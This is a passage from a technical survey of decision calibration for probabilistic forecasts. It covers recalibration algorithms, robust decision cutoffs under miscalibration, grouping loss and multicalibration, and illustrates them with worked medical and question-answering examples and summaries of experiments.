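Y is the actual outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn at random from the forecast q. A user can compute the left side from the forecasts alone. The right side is the average loss the user will incur.

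The class normally contains the rules that some user would follow by taking the forecast at face value. The loss function and the rule don't have to belong to the same user, so the forecasts must also predict what one clinic would lose by following another clinic's rule. Derr and colleagues drop this requirement from their version because they found no convincing justification for it.

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves the no-regret guarantee by comparing a clinic's own rule with another clinic's. Suppose the forecasts predict every average loss to within ε. The clinic's actual loss is then at most ε above its predicted loss, and its own rule has the lowest predicted loss. The other rule's actual loss is at most ε below its predicted loss, so switching can reduce the clinic's loss by at most 2ε. The bound on the other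 rule's loss requires the forecasts to predict that loss accurately under this clinic's loss function.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) explains that the guarantee compares a user's choices only with those that would be best under some other loss function in the class. Full calibration extends the comparison to every decision rule based on the forecast.

### Which users the common notions serve

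Zhao and colleagues show that a forecaster satisfies each older notion of calibration on the left if and only if it is decision-calibrated for the corresponding group of users on the right.

| Notion | Users |
|---|---|
| Top-answer calibration | Those who either name a class or say "I don't know". A wrong class costs 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed price between 0 and 1. |
| Classwise calibration | Those who ask about one class and answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", with any costs for the two kinds of error. |
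| Full calibration | Everyone |

The first row is easy to verify. If saying "I don't know" incurs a loss of β, a user who trusts the forecast names the top class when its probability exceeds 1 − β. The loss from "I don't know" is the same whatever the truth is, so the predicted loss can be wrong only if the top probabilities above 1 − β are wrong on average. If predicted and actual loss must match for every β, confidence must equal accuracy at every value, by the same subtraction used for cutoffs in the previous section. The owner of the 1,000 answers is one of these users. The loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from an error, so β is 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.9.

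This holds only when all errors are equally serious. Suppose a model gives each of 100 lesions a 0.6 probability of being a harmless mark, 0.3 of being a benign growth and 0.1 of being a malignant one. The actual frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top answer, "harmless", is right 60% of the time, so the model has perfect top-answer calibration on these lesions.

A clinic must decide whether to treat 100 patients. Treating a patient incurs a loss of 1, and leaving a malignant lesion untreated incurs a loss of 5. The forecast probability of malignancy is 0.1, so the expected loss from not treating is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per patient, and the clinic treats nobody. The actual rate of malignancy is 0.3, so the loss is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 per patient. The clinic's total loss is 150 instead of the 50 it expected, while treating everyone would have led to a loss of 100.

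Classwise calibration would expose this error, because the model gives malignancy a probability of 10% but malignancy occurs in 30% of cases. A good average score across classes is a weaker assurance than classwise calibration. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers users who flag a case as belonging to a class when the probability of that class exceeds a cutoff. It proves that the Brier score and the logarithmic score reflect the average results of these users, while the multiclass ECE does not.

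Perfect classwise calibration can still be inadequate for a user whose losses depend on several classes. Suppose a model distinguishes melanoma, carcinoma and benign lesions, and gives each of four forecasts to 25 patients. The loss is 3 for a missed melanoma, 2 for a missed carcinoma and 1 for treatment.

| Stated melanoma, carcinoma | Observed melanoma, carcinoma | Predicted loss if untreated | Actual loss if untreated |
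|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The model is calibrated for each class. For instance, of the 50 patients with a stated melanoma risk of 0.1, five have melanoma. The model also has top-answer calibration, since "benign" is always the top answer and is right as often as predicted. But the clinic treats the second and fourth groups when it should treat the third and fourth. The clinic expects a total loss of 85 and incurs 95, while the best plan would have resulted in a loss of 75.

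### Objections to the proofs

Derr and colleagues found Zhao and colleagues' proof of the equivalences hard to follow. They also say they couldn't follow every step of an earlier proof that full calibration implies decision calibration, so they wrote their own. Under full calibration, the average forecast matches the observed frequencies within each group of cases that get the same action, so the predicted loss must be right. They extend the proof to approximate calibration, where the error in the predicted loss is at most the calibration error times a bound on the size of the losses.

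Neither objection casts doubt on the results. For top-answer calibration, pairing one user's rule with another user's losses makes no difference, because the fixed loss for answering "I don't know" cancels out in the comparison.

It also makes no difference to exact decision calibration over all losses with K actions if the model uses finitely many forecasts. A user's loss function can then change slightly without changing any of their choices. The predicted loss stays correct under all these changes only if the forecasts are right on average in each group of cases that get the same action.

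### A test for K actions

A clinic with two treatments and the option to wait has three actions to choose from, however many diseases the model distinguishes. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider all users with at most K actions and derive one test that covers them all.

Take any rule δ, and let ℓₐ be the list of losses that action a brings under each class. The previous section's formula for the predicted loss minus the actual loss then becomes

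Σₐ ℓₐ · E[(q − Y) × 1{δ(q) = a}],

where Y is now a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The expectation is the average error of the forecasts that lead to action a, weighted by how often they occur. If no loss list has a length (the square root of its sum of squares) above 1, the worst possible gap for this rule is

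Σₐ ‖E[(q − Y) × 1{δ(q) = a}]‖.

The worst loss function has entries that line up with the errors in each group. Substituting this function removes the loss from the problem and leaves only how the rule divides the forecasts.

The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the class probabilities, so the boundary where two actions are equally good is linear. With three classes, the forecasts fill a triangle and the boundaries are straight lines. With more classes, the boundaries are flat surfaces. A forecaster is therefore decision-calibrated to within ε for all K-action users if and only if no linear division of the forecasts into K parts has a total error above ε.

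If the total error had to be exactly zero, the test would be as strict as full calibration, even for users with only two actions. Suppose a model has finitely many forecasts, plotted as points. A straight cut can separate an outermost point from the rest, so that forecast must match its observed frequencies. The same argument then applies to the remaining points, one at a time. Decision calibration needs less data than full calibration only because it tolerates small errors. If many rare forecasts are wrong in different directions, their errors mostly cancel in any large part of the forecast space, and a user with few actions can't be hurt by all of them at once.

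### The recalibration algorithm

The test also shows how to repair a model that fails it. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm repeats three steps until the total error is at most ε:

1. Find the linear division into K parts with the largest total error.
2. In each part, compute the average of the outcomes minus the average of the forecasts.
3. Add this difference to every forecast in the part, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid list of probabilities.

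In the first lesion example, all 100 lesions have the same forecast, so they fall in the same part. The average outcome is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the average forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the correction is (0, −0.2, +0.2). Under the new forecast, the expected loss of not treating is 1.5, which exceeds the loss from treating, so the clinic now treats these patients.

The second example takes two rounds of correction. No division into two parts has a larger total error than the clinic's own, which puts the second and fourth groups on one side. The model overstates the probability of carcinoma by 0.1 on average among the patients the clinic treats and understates it by 0.1 on average among the others. The first correction removes these average errors by lowering the probability of carcinoma by 0.1 for the treated patients and raising it by 0.1 for the others, and it changes the probability of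 a benign lesion by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Original forecast | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 |

After one round, the clinic treats the third and fourth groups, which is the best plan. Its loss falls from 95 to 75, but it still expects to lose 90. The second round corrects the melanoma probabilities on each side of the new division, and the expected loss falls to 75, matching the actual loss. Real data have many more forecasts, and the results are seldom this exact.

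As in threshold recalibration, each round brings the forecasts closer to the observed frequencies. In the example, the average squared distance falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and then to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that each round reduces the squared error by at least ε²/K, so the algorithm stops after O(K/ε²) rounds. Because the squared error falls each round, the algorithm can't reach decision calibration by discarding information, as a forecaster that always gave the class frequencies would. With a finite sample, the squared error on new cases can rise, but only by a small amount that shrinks with more data.

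### How much data and computation it takes

Zhao and colleagues show that the total error measured on N labelled cases exceeds or falls short of the true one by at most about

K^(3/2) × C / √N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The required sample grows with the square of the number of classes and the cube of the number of actions. This is a large improvement on exponential growth, but the bound is still loose. With seven classes and three actions, an accuracy of 0.1 would take about 130,000 labelled cases even if the constants were 1. The bound therefore can't certify a model on a typical medical dataset, and whether the method works there is a question for experiments.

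Finding the worst division is itself difficult, because there are many possible divisions and a tiny change in a boundary can move cases abruptly from one part to another. Zhao and colleagues use soft boundaries, so that each forecast belongs to every part to some degree, and search for the worst soft division by gradient descent. Passing the soft test at a given ε guarantees passing the original test. But gradient descent may miss the worst division, in which case the algorithm stops too early.

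Tang and colleagues also point out that, in practice, the soft version inverts a matrix that the provider has to estimate from data, and the estimate can be unreliable when some parts overlap heavily. They adapt the method so that it has a guarantee for finite samples, and find that the data it needs grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for their own algorithm. Halving the tolerance ε thus takes 64 times as much data with the adapted method and 16 times as much with their own.

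Other researchers have changed the definition to make the computation manageable. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proposes projected smooth calibration, for which the required data and computing time grow only polynomially with the number of classes.

### Experiments on skin lesions and everyday images

Zhao and colleagues first tested their algorithm on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes. They trained a neural network that reached about 90% accuracy. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and held back 10% for testing. All the methods began with temperature scaling, which makes every forecast more or less extreme by adjusting one number. The comparison method, Dirichlet calibration, fits a more flexible correction to all the class probabilities together.

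One loss function in the study, based on medical knowledge, assigned a high loss to leaving malignant conditions untreated and a moderate loss to treating harmless moles. Over many random splits of the data, a hospital that trusted the original forecasts usually incurred a much higher loss than it expected. After decision recalibration, the predicted and actual losses almost matched.

The main results used 500 random loss functions, each representing a user with three possible actions. The researchers drew every entry independently from a standard normal distribution. Decision recalibration reduced both the average and the largest loss estimation gap among these users, and did better than Dirichlet calibration. Most of the improvement came within about five rounds. Top-answer accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points. With five actions the results were similar, but the algorithm began to overfit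 sooner.

The second test used ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks that others had already trained for it. Zhao and colleagues recalibrated on 40,000 images and tested on 10,000, varying the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. Recalibration reduced the gap for every number of classes, but with more classes the gains were smaller, the algorithm needed more rounds and it overfitted more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average. Dirichlet calibration also reduced the gap with 10 classes but performed very badly with 1,000.

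As with threshold calibration, the main benefit in these tests was better prediction of losses. On the lesion data, the losses themselves fell only slightly.

Random loss functions are also unlike those of real users. In a random table, treating a melanoma is as likely to have a high loss as leaving it untreated, and the losses for two malignant conditions are unrelated. Real loss functions have more structure, and their worst errors may differ from those of random ones. The definition limits the largest gap among all users with three actions, which can be well above the largest gap among 500 random users. The medical loss function is more persuasive evidence, but it is a single case.

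### Losses that depend on quantities

With a fixed list of classes, the expected loss of any action is a weighted sum of the class probabilities. When the outcome is a quantity and the forecast gives only its expected value, the expected loss can't be calculated this way. An investment that gains or loses 20% with equal probability has the same expected return as one that never changes in value, but a cautious investor would prefer the second.

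The usual remedy is to forecast additional features of the outcome, such as the chance of losing more than 10%, until every relevant loss is close to a weighted sum of the features. Some families of loss functions need a very large or infinite number of features, and a method that needs more data for each added feature would be useless for them.

Tang and colleagues prove that if users always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, checking whether a model with m features is decision-calibrated takes at least on the order of √m cases, even when users have only two actions. Their proof compares two situations in which a model uses m different forecasts equally often. In the first, each outcome is slightly above or below its forecast at random, so the model is calibrated. In the second, the direction of the error is fixed for each forecast, and some user's rule picks one action for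 all the forecasts that are too low and the other for all those that are too high, so the model is not decision-calibrated. An auditor can tell the two situations apart only when the same forecast comes up twice, which takes about √m cases, as with shared birthdays.

The result is different if users respond gradually. In Tang and colleagues' version, a user chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss), so better actions are more likely but not certain. A higher β makes the user more likely to choose the best action. If β is 50 and two actions have predicted losses of 0.1 and 0.2, the user picks the worse one less than 1% of the time. For such users, an algorithm can test and repair any given model without raising the model's squared error, using an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of features.

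Choosing a worse action now and then adds at most (log K + 1)/β to the regret bound, where K is the number of actions. With two actions and a β of 50, that is about 0.034 on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. A larger β makes the user more decisive and reduces this term, but it also requires more data. The sample size in the theorem grows with the fourth power of β, so doubling β takes 16 times as many cases.

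### Forecasts made in sequence

The results so far assume that all cases come from one fixed population. Researchers have pursued a similar aim in the sequential setting described earlier, where forecasts should be right on average over the rounds in which a user takes each action.

Tang and colleagues review this work. Noarov and colleagues (2023) showed how to make such forecasts for outcomes with many components, provided the users' losses are weighted sums of those components. Roth and Shi (2024) built on their approach to give users low swap regret, with a bound that depends on the number of actions. Hu and Wu's method, described earlier, removes this dependence when there are two outcomes.

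### Models that agree in accuracy but recommend different actions

Two calibrated models can recommend different treatments for the same patient. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* proves that two decision-calibrated models can disagree in this way about a substantial share of patients. In an example with the same structure as the one in the proof, the hospital treats anyone whose chance of illness is above 0.5, and each wrong decision incurs a loss of 1.

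| Group | Patients | Share who are ill | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| C | 10 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| D | 40 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models are fully calibrated, since 13 of the 50 patients given a 0.26 probability of illness are ill, as are 45 of the 50 given 0.90. Both lead to a loss of 18. Their predictions differ for the 20 patients in groups B and C, and calibration doesn't help the hospital decide which model to follow.

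The disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong about group B. The hospital can identify this group by its pair of forecasts and check past outcomes, which show that 90% of these patients were ill. Model 1 is therefore wrong about group B, and the same check shows that model 2 is wrong about group C. After both corrections, the models lead to the same action for every patient, and the loss falls from 18 to 10.

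The paper's algorithm, ReDCal, automates this procedure for a finite set of known loss functions. It looks for a large group of cases where the models recommend different actions and at least one model predicts a meaningful difference in loss between them. It then corrects the model whose estimate of that difference is less accurate, and runs decision calibration within the group. Each round lowers one model's Brier score, so the process eventually ends, when no such group is larger than a chosen size.

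The decision calibration step is needed because making two models' probabilities agree can still lead to worse decisions. An earlier method, Reconcile, only makes the probabilities agree. Suppose one patient is healthy and another is ill. Model 1 gives them illness probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, while model 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Reconcile can move model 1 to model 2's values, which improves its Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36. But model 1 originally led to the right decision for the healthy patient, and after the change it leads to the wrong decision for both.

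On ImageNet and the skin-lesion images, ReDCal reduced the actual loss more than Reconcile did, although Reconcile improved the Brier score more. Decision calibration alone also reduced the loss, and running ReDCal afterwards reduced it further. These experiments evaluated the models with the same loss functions used to calibrate them, an advantage that a provider with unknown users doesn't have.

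## Acting on forecasts that are only partly calibrated

A user who can't improve a forecast can still change how they act on it. The right change depends on what they know about the miscalibration. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) assumes the user knows only how large the miscalibration can be. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) assumes the user knows which calibration tests the forecast passes.

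### A cutoff for errors of a known size

Suppose the owner of the 1,000 answers believes that, at every confidence the model states, the observed frequency is within α of that confidence, so α limits the maximum calibration error. If α is 0.15, answers at 0.93 could be right anywhere from 78% to 100% of the time. Using them without review could cost 2.2 each, a regret of 1.2 because a review costs 1. Reviewing them could waste at most 1 each. An owner who wants to limit regret should therefore review them, although 0.93 is above the standard cutoff of 0.9. At 0.96 the frequency could be as low as 81%, so using the answers risks a regret of only 0.9, and the owner should use them. The two risks are equal at 0.95, which becomes the new cutoff.

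Rothblum and Yona derive the general formula. Let t be the standard cutoff, A/(A + B). For α up to 0.5, the cutoff that minimises worst-case regret is:

| Standard cutoff t | New cutoff |
|---|---|
| Below α/2 | 0 |
| α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| α to 1 − α | t |
| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 |

Regret here means the extra loss compared with the best fixed cutoff in hindsight. The worst case is taken over every population and every forecaster whose errors stay within α. Two cutoffs lead to different decisions only in cases where the forecast falls between them, and the average regret over those cases can't exceed the regret at the worst single forecast value, so it is enough to consider forecasters who always state the same number.

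The formula leaves cutoffs in the middle of the range unchanged, because a forecast at the cutoff could be too high or too low by α, and both errors would lead to the same regret. Near the ends, the two errors can lead to different regret because a frequency can't go above 1 or below 0. With a cutoff of 0.9, the true frequency can be at most 0.1 above the cutoff but could be much further below it, so the owner should demand more confidence. Low cutoffs fall for the same reason. If a doctor would normally treat patients with a risk above 5%, but the forecasts could be off by 7 percentage points, the cutoff falls to 3%, and a patient with a stated risk of 4% gets treatment.

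The largest gap in the three-value model from the first section is 0.05, so its owner would keep the cutoff of 0.9. If α were 0.2, the owner would review everything.

With α at 0.15, raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the worst-case regret from 1.5 to 1 per answer, but ignoring the forecast and reviewing every answer would do the same. Unlike reviewing everything, the 0.95 cutoff still lets the owner avoid some reviews if the forecasts turn out to be better than feared.

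Rothblum and Yona also give a formula for users who know only an upper limit on the ECE. If α is now that limit and t is above 1 − α, the new cutoff is the smaller of αt/(1 − t) and 1. With an ECE of up to 0.15, the owner should review everything, because 156 answers at 0.96 could all be wrong without pushing the ECE above 0.15. Using those answers would cost 1,404 more than reviewing them, whereas reviewing all 1,000 answers can't waste more than 1,000.

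### Tests on brain-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tried these cutoffs on data from two trials with 2,159 brain-injury patients, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a logistic regression to predict death and measured the benefit of hypothetical treatment decisions based on its forecasts. The model was well calibrated overall and had an AUROC of about 0.8.

They first set α to the model's actual calibration error on the test patients, which a real user wouldn't know. Over 100 random splits of the data, the cutoff based on the ECE did slightly better than the standard one, but the cutoff based on the maximum error often did harm. Few patients had a high predicted risk, so the observed frequencies in that range were erratic and the largest gap between predicted and observed risk was wide. This made the cutoff too cautious for the many low-risk patients, for whom the model was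 useful.

The remaining tests used the ECE formula. When the model was trained on few patients, the cautious cutoffs avoided some of the harm caused by the standard ones. With more training data, assuming a large α eliminated much of the model's benefit.

The clearest gain was for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen before or at admission. A model trained without this information was much worse calibrated for these patients than for others. At some standard cutoffs, using the model was worse for them than treating everyone or treating no one. Setting α to 0.2 almost eliminated this harm. But a doctor would have had to expect errors of that size in advance, and the tests with more training data show how much overestimating them can worsen decisions.

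Part of the caution comes from considering every possible distribution of forecasts. Rothblum and Yona point out that users can often see how many cases receive each forecast, even without knowing the outcomes, and suggest that this information could change the best cutoff.

### Calibration against a set of tests

A limit on the error at every forecast value amounts to approximate full calibration, which is impractical when there are many outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues instead describe partial calibration through test functions. A test function h gives each forecast value a weight, and a forecaster is calibrated against a set H of such functions if

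E[h(f) × (Y − f)] = 0 for every h in H.

Giving every forecast a weight of 1 tests whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency. A weight of 1 within a range of forecasts and 0 elsewhere tests this within that range. If H contains every weight function, the condition is full calibration.

Let q(v) be the true frequency of the outcome among cases with forecast v. The user doesn't know q, but the calibration promise rules out any q that fails

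E[h(f) × (q(f) − f)] = 0 for every h in H.

The remaining functions form a set Q of possible realities. Adding tests can only shrink Q, and it never removes q(v) = v, the reality in which every forecast is correct.

The cautious rule is the decision rule δ that maximises

min over q in Q of E[u(δ(f), q(f))],

where u is the user's utility, or loss with the sign reversed. In other words, the user chooses the rule with the best average result in the worst reality that the promise allows.

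Under this rule, a user with a fully calibrated forecast acts as if it were correct, because Q contains only q(v) = v. With no tests, any reality is possible, so the user picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The owner of the 1,000 answers would then review everything, because the loss from a review is never more than 1 and the loss from an error is 10.

Between the extremes, take the earlier model that gives 500 answers at 0.95 and 500 at 0.75, and suppose its owner knows only that its average confidence of 0.85 matches its accuracy. The worst case for an owner who responds as well as possible is that the confidences carry no information and both groups are right 85% of the time. The best response is then to review everything, for a loss of 1,000. The averages would also match if the confidences were correct, or if the 0.95 group were right only 70% of the time and the 0.75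 group always right. Taking the confidences at face value would bring a loss of 750 if they were correct, but 2,000 if the groups were right 70% and 100% of the time.

Kiyani and colleagues prove a similar result for forecasts that are calibrated on average within each of several bins. The cautious user replaces each forecast with the average forecast in its bin and chooses the best action for that number. For any finite list of tests h₁, …, hₖ, the user replaces the forecast v with the value p that minimises

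V(p) + p × Σ λᵢhᵢ(v),

where V(p) is the highest utility the user could expect if the true probability were p. The numbers λᵢ ensure that the resulting reality passes the tests, and standard optimisation methods can find them. With several outcomes, p and each λᵢ become lists. The cautious user therefore always takes some forecast at face value, though often not the one the model stated.

### When caution means trusting the forecast

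Kiyani and colleagues show that caution stops making a difference at a definite point, rather than gradually as a forecaster passes more tests. They use the version of decision calibration for a known decision problem. It has one test per action, which requires the forecasts to be right on average over the cases where a user taking them at face value would choose that action. Once H includes these tests, the best cautious rule is to take the forecast at face value, and adding further tests doesn't change this.

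An action's average utility depends only on the average frequency in the cases where the user takes it. The tests fix that average, so the face-value rule has the same utility in every possible reality. No other rule does better than the face-value rule in the reality where all forecasts are correct. That reality is always possible, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

For example, half of the 800 used answers from the section on known losses had a confidence of 0.92 and half had 0.96. Overall, 94% were right, which matches the model's average confidence. The table shows three possible cases consistent with that overall accuracy.

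| Frequency at 0.92 | Frequency at 0.96 | Loss from using all 800 | Loss from reviewing those at 0.92 and using the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.96 | 480 | 560 |
| 0.88 | 1.00 | 480 | 400 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 480 | 880 |

An owner who knows only that the average is right has good reason to use all the answers, because doing so costs 480 in every case, while the alternative could cost as much as 880.

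But the actual situation in that example was the second row, where the alternative would have saved 80. The theorem gives the best rule for someone who can't tell which row they are in, but a different rule may be better in the row they are actually in.

In this example, stronger calibration "changes nothing" only if the model keeps stating 0.92 and 0.96. In that case, a guarantee that it passes more tests doesn't change the best rule. But full recalibration would change those confidences to 0.88 and 1.00, and the owner would then review the group at 0.88.

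Kiyani and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier guarantee of no swap regret. That guarantee covers changes such as reviewing every answer the owner would have used, which here would mean a loss of 800, but not rules that treat forecasts of 0.92 and 0.96 differently. The new theorem covers every rule based on the forecast, but it compares their worst-case losses instead of their actual losses.

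In their 2025 preprint, Kiyani and colleagues described decision calibration as the "minimal" condition for trusting a forecast. The published version rightly drops that word, because a weaker condition can be enough. In the running example, a review costs 1 whatever the outcome, so the owner needs only the test on the used answers.

A provider can serve several known users by including the tests for all their decisions. Real forecasts pass these tests only approximately. If the average error in each test is at most ε, the worst case of the face-value rule is within m × L × ε of the best possible, where m is the number of actions and L is the most that any action's utility can change as the probability goes from 0 to 1. With two actions, a loss of 10 per error and an ε of 0.01, the margin is 0.2 per answer, or 200 for the whole batch.

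### The price of caution in two experiments

A user who can't influence how a developer trains a model may still know that it passes certain tests. Many neural networks compute their final output as a weighted sum of internal features, and developers often train them to minimise squared error. If the errors of such a network were correlated with its forecasts, scaling the forecasts up or down would reduce the squared error. Once training reaches the point where no such scaling reduces the error, the network passes the test h(v) = v. Kiyani and colleagues derived the cautious rule for this test and compared it with the face-value rule on two public datasets.

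The first dataset contains daily totals of bicycle rentals, with weather and calendar information. The user chose a staffing level of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. The second dataset contains house prices in California, and the user chose an investment level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. In both, the utility was 0.9 × level × outcome minus a cost that rose with the level, with outcomes rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained a small neural network on 60% of each dataset, used 20% to work out the cautious rule, and tested both rules on the rest. They also altered the test outcomes in two ways that still passed the calibration test, one the worst possible for the face-value rule and the other the worst possible for the cautious rule.

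| Average utility | Bicycles: face value | Bicycles: cautious | Housing: face value | Housing: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered outcomes | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the face-value rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

When outcomes were unchanged, caution lowered utility by about 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing. Under the change designed to hurt the face-value rule as much as possible, it raised utility by about 5% and 7%. If these are the only two possibilities, caution gives higher average utility only when the change has a probability of at least 37% for bicycles or 45% for housing. Those are high probabilities to assign to a worst-case change.

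The experiments use two constructed shifts and made-up utilities, so they confirm that the method works as the theory predicts but don't show how often it would help in practice. The housing task also has only two serious options. The highest investment level is never the best choice, even for the most expensive houses, because its extra cost of 0.15 exceeds its largest possible extra benefit of 0.135.

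### Which worst case, and which promise

Avoiding the worst loss and avoiding the worst regret can lead to opposite actions. Suppose an undetected error costs 1.2, a review costs 1, and the owner knows nothing about the model's reliability. Under Kiyani and colleagues' rule, the owner would review every answer, since 1 is less than 1.2. But using a wrong answer causes a regret of only 0.2, while reviewing a right one causes a regret of 1, so an owner following Rothblum and Yona's approach would use every answer. Neither criterion accounts for how likely the bad cases are.

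Kiyani and colleagues' theorem also assumes that each action's utility is linear in the forecast. As with the cautious investor in the previous section, this assumption can fail when the forecast gives only an expected quantity. The utility in the bicycle example, for instance, doesn't account for bicycles running out. An operator who loses customers only when demand exceeds supply needs to know how likely that is, which can't be determined from the expected number of rentals alone.

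Both methods also depend on a claim about calibration that someone has to verify. An owner can check average accuracy above a confidence cutoff with a modest sample of labelled answers, but establishing a limit on the error at every confidence value is much harder. A calibration property that holds on a network's training data may hold only roughly on new cases. If the population has changed since the check, the true frequencies may lie outside the set the user prepared for, in which case the worst-case guarantee no longer applies.

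## When cases with the same confidence carry different risks

A calibrated confidence is an average over all the cases that share it, and some of those cases can be much riskier than others. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.92. It is right on 99% of the 800 routine questions but only 64% of the 200 legal ones.

| | Answers | Errors | Loss if used | Loss if reviewed |
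|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| Legal | 200 | 72 | 720 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model is fully calibrated, because 920 of the 1,000 answers are right. With a cutoff of 0.9, the owner uses every answer and loses 800, as expected. No other rule based on the confidence alone would do better. But an owner who escalated the legal answers and used the rest would lose only 280. Calibration's guarantees don't cover this rule, because it depends on the question as well as the confidence.

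### Grouping loss

The model in this example has no discrimination, but a measure such as the AUROC can't tell the owner whether better discrimination was possible. To answer that, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, compare the confidence f with f*, the true chance that an answer is right given everything the model receives as input. The grouping loss at confidence v is the variance of f* among the answers that share that confidence:

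GL(v) = Var(f* | f = v).

Here it is 0.8 × 0.07² + 0.2 × 0.28² = 0.0196.

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error, the average grouping loss and an irreducible part. Murphy's decomposition doesn't separate the last two. In the example, the calibration error is zero, the grouping loss is 0.0196 and the irreducible part is 0.054, so the Brier score is 0.0736. Remapping the confidences can't reduce the grouping loss, because any remapping gives all 1,000 answers the same new confidence.

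Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the loss from decisions in a similar way. They compare a user who acts on the forecast as given, one who recalibrates it first, and one who knows f*. Recalibration can remove the difference between the first two users' losses, but not the difference between the second and third users' losses. In the example, the first difference is zero and the second is 520.

The difference in risk between routine and legal answers affects the owner's best choice only when the cutoff is between 0.64 and 0.99. If an undetected error cost 2, the cutoff would be 0.5 and the owner would be right to use both kinds of answer. If it cost 200, the cutoff would be 0.995 and the owner would be right to review everything.

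The variance alone doesn't determine this loss, but it does limit it. Let c be the observed frequency at some confidence and t the cutoff. As before, A is the extra loss from using a wrong answer instead of reviewing it (here 9), and B is the extra loss from reviewing a right answer instead of using it (here 1). Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the extra loss per case is at least

(A + B) × max(0, GL − V)

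and at most

½ (A + B) × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

V is the largest variance possible when every case is on the same side of the cutoff. It equals (1 − c)(c − t) if c is at or above the cutoff and c(t − c) if c is below it. For the 1,000 answers, V is 0.0016 and the limits are 180 and 607; the actual figure is 520. When c is exactly at the cutoff, V is zero, so any grouping loss causes some avoidable loss.

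### What recalibration could fix in real models

Nobody knows f* for real cases, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the grouping loss from labelled data. They sort the cases by confidence into 15 bins of equal size, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into at most five regions according to the model's internal representation of the text. If the observed frequencies differ between regions, the bin contains cases with different risks. They fit the tree on one part of the data and measure the frequencies on another, so that chance differences don't count. The estimate still tends to be too low, because it misses differences within a region.

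They tested the method on six existing hate-speech detectors, 14 datasets and 11 cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, they estimated both kinds of avoidable loss and measured how much nine corrections improved the decisions. Five were recalibration methods. The other four also used the model's representation of the text, for example by retraining the model's last layer or training a second model on top of the first.

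The estimated loss from miscalibration accounted for 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression helped (r² = 0.88). The ECE, which does not depend on the cutoff, predicted this improvement very poorly. The estimated loss from grouping accounted for about half of the variation in the other four methods' gains over isotonic regression. The ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC each accounted for a tenth or less of that variation.

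Isotonic regression did better than the four other recalibration methods and ran at least ten times faster. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated recalibration would bring little further improvement. Retraining the last layer or adding a second model improved decisions further, but one of the added models took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

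This evidence is narrower than the number of combinations suggests, because all the datasets concern hate speech, three are mixtures of the others, and each pairing of model and dataset appears at 11 cutoffs. For hate speech, though, the estimates did show when recalibration would be enough. If both estimated losses are small and the owner still loses too much, the remedy is to collect more information about each case.

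### Multicalibration

An owner who knows which kinds of cases might differ can require calibration within each of them. This is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a chosen collection of groups, it requires

|E[Y − f | the case is in group G and f is in bin b]| ≤ κ

for every group G and every confidence bin b that contain enough cases together. The tolerance κ is a small number, and the groups may overlap. The example model fails this test for legal questions, where the gap is 0.28. If κ is zero and each bin holds a single value, no rule based on the forecast alone can do better within any of the groups than taking the forecast at face value.

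A developer can correct a model that fails the test by repeating two steps:

1. Find a group and a bin where the average confidence differs from the observed frequency by more than κ.
2. Shift the confidence of those cases by the difference.

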